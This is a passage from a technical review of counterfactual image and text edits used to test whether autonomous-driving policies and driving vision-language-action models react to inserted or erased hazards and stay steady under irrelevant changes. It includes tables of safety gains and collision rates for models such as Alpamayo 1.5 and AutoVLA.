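In the fourth step, an object detector, Faster R-CNN, checks whether the pedestrian has been removed. The detector is not used in the editing or in the policies. It found the pedestrian in all of the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. In that 8.5%, something recognisable as a person remained, so a policy that still slowed down may have been right. Incomplete erasure therefore makes policies look less responsive than they are.

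The filled patch can cause the opposite error if the policy reacts to the patch itself. To measure this, Yang and colleagues filled patches of empty road. The effect was 5–17% as large as that of erasing a pedestrian, so most of the latter came from the pedestrian's absence. They treat the figure as a bound, but it may be somewhat low, because plain asphalt is easier to fill convincingly than the railings and parked cars behind a real pedestrian.

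*What Do They See?* (2026) describes a set of nuScenes images in which an editing tool removed each detected object in turn, and argues against blacking out or blurring the object instead. The images used to train a policy contain no black rectangles on the road, so a changed plan might be a response to the rectangle rather than to the object's absence.

If a pedestrian is removed from only one of several cameras or past frames, the policy receives contradictory evidence. Yang and colleagues edited only the front camera and kept only frames in which the pedestrian appeared in no other view. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited every view to remove the object that a VLA had named in its written reasoning. A detector found the object in the first frame where it was visible,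 a segmentation network outlined it, and a video model tracked the outlined object through that camera's later frames. People corrected the outlines by hand. For Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA VLA that takes input from four cameras, 157 objects required 1,332 outlines, or between eight and nine images per object.

Erasing only what lies inside a vehicle's outline can leave its shadow, its reflection on a wet road or the red glare of its tail lights, any of which can reveal the vehicle. Manalu and colleagues compared three removal tools by having five annotators rate samples of the output on a five-point scale. For removing these traces, ObjectClear scored 4.67, RORem 3.44 and DiffuEraser 3.21. ObjectClear can change the image outside the outline it receives, so its edits can alter more pixels but come closer to changing only whether the object is there. Some edits still failed, and the researchers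 discarded any image pair in which the remaining traces identified the object, such as a tail-light glow with no car.

### Rendering an object into every view

Inserting an object, unlike removing one, does not require guessing what was behind it, but the object must look as if the cameras had recorded it. Theodoridis and colleagues draw three-dimensional models of people and cars into real scenes.

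1. They choose one of 42 human figures or seven cars and a point on the path that the ego vehicle later took. The LiDAR scan must show that the space is free.
2. They fit a plane to the laser points within 4 m and stand the object on it, so that it neither floats nor sinks.
3. For each past frame, they work out where the object would have been. A crossing pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and appears at successive points of a stride, with motion blur.
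4. They render the object for each camera, using that camera's lens distortion, light estimated from the image and a soft shadow where the object touches the ground.
5. They hide any part that a nearer real object would cover, which they work out from an estimated depth map scaled to the laser distances.
6. They match the object's blur, noise and colours to the surrounding image.
7. A program verifies that no pixel has changed outside the object and its shadow.

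One scene can require 16 edited images, one for each of four cameras at four moments. The last step rules out accidental changes elsewhere in the picture, but it can't make the object look convincing. The method does not render direct sunlight or the long shadows it casts, so on a bright day an inserted pedestrian lacks the kind of shadow real pedestrians have.

A policy might drive into an inserted pedestrian because the figure looks artificial and the policy does not register it as a person. Theodoridis and colleagues ran a detector, D-FINE-X, on the edited front-camera images, and it found 99.3% of the inserted objects in the right place. The lowest rate for any combination of dataset, object and distance was 95.7%. A network trained on ordinary photographs can clearly recognise the objects, but a driving policy is a different network and might not. Ruling out the artificial look as the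 cause requires a hazard that was not drawn into the image.

### Changing only the stated speed

Theodoridis and colleagues created a collision hazard without changing the image. They selected 308 NAVSIM scenes with a real, nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead, and changed only the speed that the policy receives as a number. At the new speed, the car would hit the vehicle in 0.5 to 2 seconds.

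None of the three models tested on these scenes (ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM) produced a safe plan when the collision was a second away or less. At 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough. At two seconds, 23% to 29% were safe. Every vehicle in this check was real, so an artificial appearance cannot explain these failures and is not needed to explain the similar failures in front of inserted cars. The evidence is less direct for pedestrians, because the check did not include any.

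Yang and colleagues make the same kind of edit when they replace the recorded speed in their NAVSIM scenes with 4 or 8 m/s. This edit is easy to make and leaves no artefacts in the images, but other inputs also contain information about speed. AutoVLA, one of their six policies, receives four frames from each of three cameras. If the car was standing still, those frames show a motionless street while the stated speed is 8 m/s. Theodoridis and colleagues avoided this contradiction by using only models that take a single frame as input. AutoVLA's plans at the substituted speeds are therefore weaker evidence than its plans at the recorded speed.

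### Editing by written instruction

Recent image editors accept a request in plain language, which removes the need for outlines, laser scans and three-dimensional models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues made all their pairs this way with the editor FLUX.2. They used the dataset's annotations to find 400 daytime frames with a vehicle 5 to 30 m ahead in the same lane, and 400 with nothing within 40 m. They asked the editor to remove the vehicle from each frame in the first set and add a pedestrian to each frame in the second, "keeping everything else unchanged". For changes to night or rain, they asked it to keep the layout and all objects.

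Such a request does not guarantee the intended result, so two annotators inspected every image. They accepted an image only if the requested change was complete, the road, other road users and viewpoint were unchanged, and the picture looked real. They rejected 1.82% of the first attempts, which the researchers regenerated or replaced. Inspection by eye catches a missing car but not a slight change in texture across the whole image.

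The instruction also placed the pedestrian only "in front of the camera", without giving a distance. The missing distance matters little for comparing encoders, as SparseWAM does, but it matters a great deal for judging a plan, because an extra 6 m can be the difference between an unavoidable collision and routine braking.

Luo and colleagues give the editor more guidance. For each nuScenes scene, a vision-language model selects the relevant cameras, specifies a position relative to the car and writes an instruction for each view. After the edit, another network estimates which patch of ground the hazard occupies, and this patch serves as the reference for judging the plan. But no component enforces the geometry across cameras, so agreement between the views depends on the wording of the instructions and on a later review by a vision-language model.

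That review accepted 92.31% of 3,446 edits, and people who inspected 168 of the accepted edits confirmed 163. The acceptance rate is about twice that in *AutoMT*, where fewer than half of the edits passed. The editor wasn't necessarily twice as good, because Luo and colleagues had first screened 17,850 combinations of scene and hazard and edited only the 19% that seemed suitable, and the two projects applied different checks.

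Another way to control the editor is to restrict which edits can be requested. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a vision-language model to propose at most one edit per scene from a list of ten, such as turning a green light red, adding a pedestrian or moving a stop sign. If no edit on the list suits the scene, the scene is skipped. The edited picture replaces the front-camera image, while the car's past motion and intended route stay the same. This limits each request to a single object, although the editor may still alter something else.

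For lighting, a formula can replace the generative editor. Yang and colleagues darken each image f, with pixel values between 0 and 1, by computing

f′ = clip[0.45 · sat(f)^2.2 ⊙ τ + noise],

where sat reduces the colour saturation to 45%, τ is a blue tint, the symbol ⊙ applies it to each colour channel, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Before tint and noise, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 falls to about 0.1. The formula cannot invent or delete a car, as a generative editor might. It does not produce a real night either, since no headlights or street lamps come on.

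Darkening an image can also hide pedestrians. The detector found 89.9% of the pedestrians after this edit, compared with all of them before it. Where a pedestrian has become hard to see, a changed plan may reflect lost information rather than a reaction to the lighting itself. Flawed edits of both kinds affected the results. Over all pairs, erasing the pedestrian moved the plans 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image, depending on the policy. Over the pairs that the detector had verified, the range was 0.30 to 0.64, so darkening still had the larger effect for every policy.

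### When an edited scene is not a valid test

Software engineers met this problem earlier with image classifiers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one that a person can confidently give a label from the task's domain. A valid input need not be realistic, since a crudely altered photograph of a dog may look absurd and still be recognisable as a dog.

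One study compared automatic validity checks with the judgments of 220 people who assessed images from five test generators. The automatic checks accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. The more serious problem was that many valid images no longer had the label the generator assumed. For photographs of house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their original digit on average. People readily accepted the images from one generator, Sinvad, as house numbers, but only 9% still showed the original digit, so what was counted as a classifier error was usually the correct answer.

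An edited street scene can fail in the same way, looking fine even though the required response is no longer the one the tester expects. *DILLEMA* (2025) reports a human check of driving images altered by a generative tool that was supposed to preserve their content. The road was preserved in 98.9% of the usable answers and vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians in only 84.6%, a very uncertain figure because it rests on 13 answers. Still, losing a pedestrian is a particularly bad error, because a policy that correctly drives on will appear to have missed someone.

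Checking a random sample of edits isn't enough, as the same tool's results for ordinary image classification show. People confirmed the expected label for 99.7% of a general sample, but judged valid only 82.7% of the images the classifier got wrong. Bad edits are more common among the failures because a correct answer counts as an error when the expected label is wrong.

Invalid edits account for a larger share of the recorded failures when the policy rarely fails. Suppose that 3% of 1,000 edits are invalid and that each invalid edit produces an apparent failure. If the policy fails on 3% of the 970 valid pairs, the tester will record 59 failures, of which 30 are false. If it fails on 80% of them, the 30 false failures are less than 4% of the total. The tester therefore has to inspect the recorded failures more carefully when the policy is good.

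An edited scene can also be inconsistent without any visible flaw. When an editor adds a fallen tree to a recorded street, the surrounding traffic still moves as though the road were clear. Tang and colleagues therefore made two versions of each scene, one with the surrounding traffic and one without moving vehicles, so that the driving decision would depend more on the inserted object and the road. They also asked people to rate the realism of 250 edited images and 75 real ones, without telling them which were which. The edited images scored slightly lower, at 4.31 against 4.58 for the real ones.

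No single check covers all of these errors. A detector can show whether the object is present, and a person can judge whether the scene makes sense, but neither check shows what the policy reacted to. To find that out, the tester needs a control, such as the filled patches on empty road. For inserted objects, the control is the same figure standing safely beside the car's path. Theodoridis and colleagues made such harmless copies for training, so that a model would not learn to brake at any sign of editing.

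### Searching for the smallest change that flips a decision

All of these methods begin with an edit that somebody has chosen. Research on explaining neural networks often works in reverse, starting from a different decision and searching for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. This is called a counterfactual explanation. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to street images and a network that judges whether a car can go forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

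They first represent the image as 40 "blobs", each roughly an object, with numbers φ for its position and shape and ψ for its appearance. A generator network G turns the full set of blobs, z, back into a picture. Starting from the blobs φ⁰ and ψ⁰ of the original image, the search minimises

L(M(G(z)), y) + λ · Σₖ (‖φₖ − φ⁰ₖ‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψ⁰ₖ‖₁).

The first term is small when the network gives the opposite decision, y. The second adds up how much each blob has changed, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Because the second term uses absolute differences, the search tends to change a few objects rather than shift all of them slightly. In one scene where the network had judged that the car could go left, the search moved the parked cars on the left closer, and the decision flipped. The researchers could also restrict the search to a single yellow car or to the road, where it added a double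 line.

Adversarial noise also flips decisions with a tiny change, but people can't see the change, so it explains little. Zemni and colleagues therefore require an explanation to be meaningful as well as minimal. Editing objects makes the change visible, but it requires regenerating the entire picture. The method therefore includes a term that keeps the network's internal response to the regenerated, unedited scene close to its response to the original photograph.

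*DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) tests LC-LLM, a language model that reads a written description of a motorway scene and plans whether to change lanes. The method starts with scenes in which LC-LLM chose a safe manoeuvre and searches for small changes to the speeds, positions or vehicle types in the description that would make it choose a dangerous one. At each step, the method uses LC-LLM's gradients to find a direction that favours the dangerous decision. A second language model then rewrites the description with a bias in that direction and towards the original wording, so that the text stays readable. The search flipped the decision while keeping the text well formed and close to the original in 61.3% of cases for a planner built on Llama 3, 69.4% for Mistral and 34.4% for Qwen 2.5.

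Two planners were trained with known shortcuts to test whether such a search finds the real cause of a decision. One relied on whether the ego vehicle was a car or a truck, and the search changed that word in 17 of 19 explanations, compared with 8.0% of the words that carried no shortcut. The other relied on the last digit of the surrounding vehicles' speeds, and the search changed those digits in 52.9% of cases and other positions in 5.3%. The search can therefore expose cues that a tester might not think to edit.

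For the ordinary planner, the search most often changed the car's sideways speed. Cardiel and colleagues conclude that the planner relies on this speed as a shortcut for changing lanes to the right. Their conclusion is less convincing because the search moved the values from between −0.43 and 0 to between −4.0 and −0.47. These edits changed few characters, but a car already moving right several times faster may well be changing lanes. When Cardiel and colleagues retrained the planner without sideways speed and acceleration, collisions fell only from 753 to 736.

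The maker of a challenge input decides the correct response before running the policy, so a different response counts as an error. A counterfactual search selects an edit because it changes the model's decision, and the new decision may be reasonable. The search also needs the model's gradients, whereas testing a challenge pair only requires running the policy twice. But a search can suggest which pairs to make. If changing a neighbouring car's speed from 98 to 97 km/h flips the plan, a tester can turn that edit into a must-not-change pair and try it in other scenes.

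## Do driving policies react when the change demands it?

Driving policies mostly fail to react as the change demands. In three studies from the autumn of 2026, researchers erased hazards from recorded scenes or inserted new ones, and most of the plans that should have avoided the hazard did not. Some plans hardly changed, while others shifted by a metre or two without becoming safer. Results for one model, Alpamayo 1.5, conflict, because it barely reacted to pedestrians in one study but braked for many of them in another.

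### Pedestrians the policy would otherwise reach

Yang and colleagues ran their erased-pedestrian test on six policies. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 have no language model, while SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 are VLAs. SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator. The frames included the 246 NAVSIM scenes and 236 frames from nuScenes, where the pedestrians near the car's path were roughly 5 to 15 m ahead.

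F is the ADE between the policy's plan with the pedestrian in view and its plan with the pedestrian removed, over the first 2.5 seconds. The researchers counted a response as avoidance only if F was at least 0.5 m and the plan also gained at least 0.5 m of average clearance from the pedestrian. At the recorded speeds, F also had to exceed the shift in the same policy's plan when they darkened the image.

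On the NAVSIM scenes, 787 cases required a reaction because the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of the pedestrian's position. The response was avoidance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%), and in one of 53 when only the recorded speeds were counted.

The count of 15 may be too low because the criterion averages clearance. In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 8 m/s with a pedestrian standing 12 m ahead. A plan that ignores the pedestrian reaches them after 1.5 seconds and then moves away on the other side, which raises its average clearance. A plan that brakes evenly and stops 2 m short is still close to the pedestrian at the end. Over 2.5 seconds, the two plans have almost the same average clearance, so this correct stop would not count as avoidance.

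But this flaw cannot explain the main result. In the example, the correct stop halves the planned distance from 20 m to 10 m. Across the 787 cases, the median change was at most 0.08 m for every policy, so the typical plan hardly slowed down.

A median can still hide a minority of good stops. The study's second measure, hazard sensitivity, would register them. It combines four properties of a plan:

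- A is 1 if the plan never touches the pedestrian and 0 if it does.
- C is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to the range from 0 to 1.
- T is the time until the plan first comes within 1 m of the pedestrian, as a fraction of the 2.5 seconds, or 1 if it never does.
- S is the average clearance in metres.

Hazard sensitivity is the average improvement that comes from seeing the pedestrian,

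HS = ¼ · [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS)],

where Δ stands for the value with the pedestrian in view minus the value without, and tanh keeps the last term between −1 and 1. The stop in the example scores about 0.5. A policy that ignores pedestrians scores 0, and a negative score means that seeing the pedestrian made the plan more dangerous.

| Policy | Planned distance relative to the human driver's | Hazard sensitivity | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible / erased |
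|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 11.2% / 11.2% |

These figures come from the nuScenes frames. When Yang and colleagues replaced Xᴼ with the recorded human path, the score was 0.57. This is only a rough standard, because a human's path can differ from a policy's plan for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian, but the gap is large. DiffusionDriveV2's 0.10 is about what a policy would score if it made the example stop one time in five and otherwise planned as though nobody were there. Alpamayo 1.5's score is about what such a policy would get if it stopped one time in fifty.

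Showing the policies the pedestrian also made some plans worse. It turned a collision into a clean pass 21 times for SimLingo and 9 times for DiffusionDrive, but turned a clean pass into a collision 30 times for SimLingo and 5 times for DiffusionDrive. The difference for DiffusionDrive could easily be due to chance.

Collision rates depend more on how far a policy plans to drive than on whether it can see the pedestrian. Erasing the pedestrian changed each policy's rate by at most 3.9 percentage points, while rates ranged from 3.1% to 40.5% across policies. AutoVLA planned to drive about as far as the human driver did, and it hit the pedestrian in roughly three out of ten cases whether or not the pedestrian had been erased.

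Unfamiliar images may have contributed to the low scores. SimLingo had trained on simulated images, and the three policies without a language model had trained on NAVSIM data, so the nuScenes frames were new to all four. But avoidance was still very rare on the NAVSIM scenes, where only SimLingo was working with an unfamiliar kind of data.

### Obstacles placed in the path

A pedestrian near the car's path may require only a slight adjustment. Theodoridis and colleagues made the need to react clearer by putting the obstacle where the car was about to drive. They used 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset, all with the car moving at between 5 and 40 km/h. Each scene has versions with a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian and a stationary car, each placed at the four distances the recorded car covered in 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds.

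AutoVLA, ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM were tested on the NAVSIM scenes because they were trained on NAVSIM data. Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, were trained mainly on NVIDIA's recordings and were evaluated on both parts of the test.

Let yᴼ be the plan that a model makes for the original scene, yᴱ its plan for the edited scene Sᴱ, and P the percentage of plans that are safe. The safety gain is

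ΔP = P(yᴱ; Sᴱ) − P(yᴼ; Sᴱ).

Both terms use the edited scene. If the experimenters had scored yᴼ in the original scene, the difference would have mixed the model's reaction with the added difficulty of the obstacle. Scoring only yᴱ would have credited models for avoiding the obstacle by accident, which Alpamayo 2 often did on the NAVSIM scenes. When a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead, 52.0% of its plans avoided the person, but so did 43.4% of the plans it had made without seeing the pedestrian. Most of those 43.4% left the drivable area or hit something else.

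The time to impact determines how hard the car must brake. A car that holds its speed v covers the distance vτ in the time τ, so to stop within that distance it must decelerate at

a = v² / (2vτ) = v / (2τ).

At 40 km/h, the fastest speed in the test, a car must brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop for an obstacle two seconds away, which is ordinary braking. With half a second left, it must brake at 11 m/s², more than it can manage. Theodoridis and colleagues found that braking could not prevent the collision in 22% of the NAVSIM scenes and 28% of the NVIDIA scenes at half a second, and in none at the longer times. Excluding the unavoidable cases changed each safety gain by at most 0.2 percentage points, because the models avoided almost no collisions at half a second anyway.

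At two seconds, where every collision was avoidable, the safety gains in percentage points were as follows.

| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
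| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |

The best result in the test came from Alpamayo 1.5 in the NVIDIA scenes with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, but 62.0% of its plans there were still unsafe. Its gain fell to 21.6 points when the pedestrian was 1.5 seconds away, 5.1 at one second and 0.2 at half a second.

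On the NAVSIM scenes, the models generally reacted most to stationary cars and least to crossing pedestrians. On NVIDIA's scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 gained more for pedestrians than for cars. It described the inserted car as stationary in only about a third of its written explanations, and Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that training had led it to treat vehicles ahead as moving. A crossing pedestrian may also be easier to avoid than a standing one, because slowing a little can give the person time to leave the car's path.

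A plan can be useful without preventing a collision, so the experimenters also compared contact speeds in scenes where both plans led to one. For a standing pedestrian 1.5 seconds away in NVIDIA's scenes, seeing the person lowered Alpamayo 1.5's average contact speed from 20.8 to 10.5 km/h. For the four models trained on NAVSIM, the reduction was always less than 2 km/h. A safety gain near zero therefore reflects different behaviour in the two groups, as the Alpamayo models often braked too little to prevent the collision, while the others hardly braked.

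The trajectory invariance rate is the share of pairs in which the plan barely changes, meaning that the ADE between yᴼ and yᴱ stays below a chosen threshold. With a 5 cm threshold, AutoVLA's rate was 34.9% for crossing pedestrians, 19.4% for standing pedestrians and 17.3% for cars.

AutoVLA's published description and its released code specify different side cameras. The figures above are for the cameras in the code. With the cameras in the description, the invariance rate for crossing pedestrians was 61.4%, but the model's failure to avoid the obstacle was much the same with either set.

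### Plans that move without becoming safer

The third study covers a much wider range of hazards. Starting from 850 nuScenes scenes, Luo and colleagues made 3,181 test pairs, each with an inserted hazard. Their 21 tasks include a hidden pedestrian stepping into the car's path, a collapsed road surface, changed traffic signals and vehicles blocking an intersection. For each pair, they marked a region of the ground that the car should not enter. Like Theodoridis and colleagues, they judged a plan by where it took the car, without requiring any one manoeuvre.

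The unsafe rate is the share of plans in which the car's outline enters the marked region. Their main measure, hazard clearance compliance, also considers how much room the plan leaves. A plan that enters the region scores 0. Any other plan scores

min(d / d_safe, 1),

where d is its smallest distance from the region and d_safe is the clearance that the task requires. Passing at half the required distance therefore earns half a point.

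| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance compliance | Average shift of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

All seven planners changed their plans by well over a metre on average, yet at least 78% of each planner's plans entered the hazard region. The planners mostly changed how far they would drive along the road rather than their sideways position. Impromptu VLA's plans changed most, but they were no safer than those of ST-P3, a planner from 2022.

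The study does not report how often the plans for the original scenes would have entered the same regions, so we cannot calculate a safety gain. Some of the plans that stayed clear may have done so by luck, and the similar scores across kinds of hazard give some reason to suspect this. AutoVLA's compliance was between 9.6% and 12.9% for all six hazard families, and Impromptu VLA's was between 17.9% and 20.3%. If the planners were responding to what they saw, we would expect larger differences between a pedestrian, a red light and a hole in the road.

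Some of the shift may also come from the edits themselves, since the study has no harmless edits for comparison. DrivoR does well on NAVSIM, and its last place here may partly reflect the different cameras used in nuScenes, where these scenes come from. Theodoridis and colleagues chose scenes that matched each model's training data to avoid this kind of mismatch.

Yang and colleagues also found no consistent direction in how plans moved, without inserting anything. At the recorded speeds, 121 plans moved by at least 0.5 m and by more than they did when the image was darkened. Of these, 43 increased the average clearance from the pedestrian and 42 reduced it. DiffusionDrive seldom reacted, but when it did, its plans usually moved away from the pedestrian, with a median gain of 2.16 m. SimLingo reacted more often than the other five policies combined, moving closer in 32 cases and away in 13.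 The averaging problem described above affects these counts too, since a plan that stops just short of a person can lose average clearance, but many of SimLingo's plans would have to be such stops to explain its result.

*What Do They See?* tested which objects affect a planned path by removing each detected object in turn from 210 crowded nuScenes frames, which produced 3,062 edited images. The model tested was Alpamayo 1, an earlier version of Alpamayo 1.5. It draws several possible paths at random, so the paper averaged the paths for each image and measured the distance between the averages with and without the object. Removing a bus moved the average path by 0.66 m, a truck by 0.51 m, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m.

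Traffic lights are small, so their influence suggests that the model responds partly to what an object means. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 m, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 m. Red lights should have the larger effect, since they are a reason to stop and green lights usually change little. However, the software could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 traffic lights.

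Other results are harder to reconcile with a policy that picks out the relevant hazard. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path. Large objects tended to rank highest, perhaps because they matter more in traffic, but also because removing them repaints more of the image.

The rankings also changed when the experimenters repeated the test with different random seeds, with only 39.7% of the top-three objects staying in the top three. Plans from this family of models vary considerably by chance. Theodoridis and colleagues found that redrawing only the random noise moved a single Alpamayo 1.5 plan by 0.68 m on average. Averaging several paths reduces this variation, but a shift of 0.46 m for an individual pedestrian may still be partly noise.

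The model's plans can also be compared with the path the human driver took. The human drove with all the objects present, so removing one that mattered should usually move the model's plan further from that path. In 49.3% of cases, the model's best path moved closer instead, which is about what random shifts would produce. The test was also far from normal driving, because the model received one still image from the front camera and nothing from the other cameras.

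Some planners sometimes respond in the expected direction. The edits in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* included changing 193 lights from green to red and adding 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. In the examples presented as successful, such edits shortened the planned path or added braking. Because these examples were chosen as successes, we can't tell from them how often an edit triggers the right reaction.

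### Changes described only in words

A vision-language-action model accepts text as well as images, so a tester can describe a change without showing it. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) left the nuScenes images unchanged and asked, for instance, what the car would do if the light turned red. They then compared the model's new path with a reference path made for the changed scene.

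A language model, not a human driver, produced these reference paths. It placed the waypoints one at a time while a program checked each for collisions, lane position and feasible motion. Chembu and colleagues discarded 177 of 1,177 paths in a final check, leaving 1,000. Of these, 209 concern what the car should do next, and 791 concern what it would have done over the previous moments if the scene had been different. Planners do not normally answer questions about the past, and the researchers treat this second group as a stress test.

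The table shows how often each of nine driving models kept essentially the same path and how often its path clearly changed in the required direction.

| Model | Path unchanged | Clear change in the required direction |
|---|---|---|
| WiseAD | 17.5% | 48.7% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 42.0% | 20.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 34.0% | 16.8% |
| Impromptu VLA | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| OmniDrive | 46.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenREAD | 42.9% | 10.2% |
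| ReCogDrive | 89.0% | 3.9% |
| SimLingo | 80.4% | 3.4% |
| Orion | 98.7% | 0.0% |

Models could often answer questions about the change without adjusting their planned paths to suit it. Impromptu VLA answered 69.3% of the benchmark's questions correctly, the best result among the driving models, but only 15.0% of its paths changed as they should have.

Chembu and colleagues distinguish models that stay frozen, swerve wildly or fall back on a short, generic path. The second label is doubtful for some models. They assign it when a model's error against the new reference path is much larger than its ordinary planning error, but an accurate planner that ignores the text will show the same pattern, because the reference path has moved and its own has not. ReCogDrive's error rose from 1.19 m to 4.30 m on the forward-looking questions, but 89.0% of all its paths were unchanged, so it can hardly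 have swerved in most cases.

The larger difficulty is that the text contradicts the cameras. If a prompt mentions a red light while the image shows a green one, a policy that follows the image may be doing the right thing. An unchanged path shows that the text did not affect the plan, but the policy might still have reacted to a visible red light. ReCogDrive also reacted very little to visible obstacles in edited images, which supports the less favourable reading that it fails to react when it should. There is no similar test with edited images for Orion.

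### Why the results for Alpamayo 1.5 differ

All three studies with edited images tested AutoVLA, and it did poorly in each. Alpamayo 1.5 had a hazard sensitivity of only 0.01 in the test by Yang and colleagues, but a safety gain of up to 35.7 points in the one by Theodoridis and colleagues. Several differences between the tests could have contributed to this contrast.

The first possible explanation is the time available. On the nuScenes frames, most of the pedestrians in the car's path were 5 to 12 m ahead. At the substituted speed of 8 m/s, the car would reach them in 0.6 to 1.5 seconds. Theodoridis and colleagues found little or no gain at the shorter end of this range. Yang and colleagues found that, for Alpamayo 1.5 and four of the other policies, the benefit of seeing a pedestrian tended to fall as the required deceleration rose. Both studies suggest that the reaction is weakest when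 the danger is most urgent. But at 4 m/s, the same pedestrians were 1.25 to 3 seconds away, so a shortage of time cannot explain all of the difference.

The inputs probably matter more. In NVIDIA's scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 received the four camera views it was built for, with frames 0.1 seconds apart. In the NAVSIM scenes, it received three views, with frames 0.5 seconds apart. Its gain at two seconds fell from 35.1 to 8.7 points for crossing pedestrians and from 35.7 to 17.6 points for standing ones. The scenes also differed, so the inputs may not explain the whole drop.

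Yang and colleagues had to map the nuScenes cameras approximately onto the views Alpamayo 1.5 takes as input. They regard nuScenes as familiar to the model because its training data included material made from that dataset. But an unusual camera arrangement can impair a model's performance even on familiar streets. The substituted speeds may also have contradicted the past frames the model receives, as they could for AutoVLA.

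The hazards also differed. Theodoridis and colleagues placed the object directly in front of the car, in scenes where the human driver had continued along the path, so the object was a new and obvious reason to stop. The pedestrians that Yang and colleagues erased were real, and some were beside the path. A plan that would pass 0.9 m from someone, without touching them, could count as needing a reaction. A small adjustment would be enough in such a case, but it would earn a low score.

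The length of the plan is a less likely explanation. Yang and colleagues used the first 2.5 seconds and Theodoridis and colleagues the first four, so the shorter window would miss late braking. But it could also make a policy look safer, because a car that slowed a little and hit the pedestrian after three seconds would count as avoiding the collision in the first study and as causing one in the second.

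Erasing real pedestrians from NVIDIA's own recordings, at the recorded speeds and with about two seconds to impact, would help show whether Alpamayo 1.5 scored low because of the unfamiliar inputs or the placement of the hazard. If the model still did not react to the pedestrians, the unfamiliar inputs could not be the main cause, and the placement of the hazard would be more likely.

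## Do driving policies hold steady when the change demands nothing?

Driving policies hold steady under some irrelevant changes but not others. When Yang and colleagues darkened the camera images, three of their six policies planned to drive faster. In a simulator, harmless additions such as crowds on the pavement lowered the scores of most of the better policies by only a few per cent. But rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered one policy's score by about a fifth.

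### Darker images

Yang and colleagues divide the average shift from erasing the pedestrian by the average shift from darkening the image. A policy that responds to pedestrians and ignores lighting would have a ratio well above 1, but the highest was 0.47.

| Policy | Pedestrian shift ÷ lighting shift | Planned speed in the darkened image | Average clearance from the pedestrian in the darkened image |
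|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | +37% | −0.37 m |
| LTF | 0.23 | +12% | −0.24 m |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 | −8% | +0.15 m |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | +16% | −0.47 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | −0.3% | +0.005 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.25 | −2% | +0.03 m |

A low ratio alone doesn't show that a policy is unsteady. It can come from a weak response to the pedestrian as well as from a strong response to the light, and these policies hardly responded to pedestrians. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, has one of the lower ratios, yet darkening changed its planned speed by only 2% and its clearance by 3 cm.

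The direction of the change is more informative. Some testers require a car to slow down in the dark, so DiffusionDriveV2's slightly slower plans, which also kept further from the pedestrian, are defensible. No sensible rule calls for driving faster in the dark, but three policies planned to do so. DiffusionDrive's 37% increase in speed matters most. The policy had seemed safe mainly because it planned to cover half the distance that human drivers covered, and driving faster removes part of that margin.

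DiffusionDriveV2 is the only one of the six that uses LiDAR as well as cameras, and darkening does not change the LiDAR input. This may have helped keep it from speeding up, but AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, which use only cameras, did not speed up either.

### Pedestrians who are out of the way

For erased pedestrians who were at least 1 m clear of the planned path, and so required no reaction, Yang and colleagues compute a specificity score,

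SP = exp(−D / 0.5 m),

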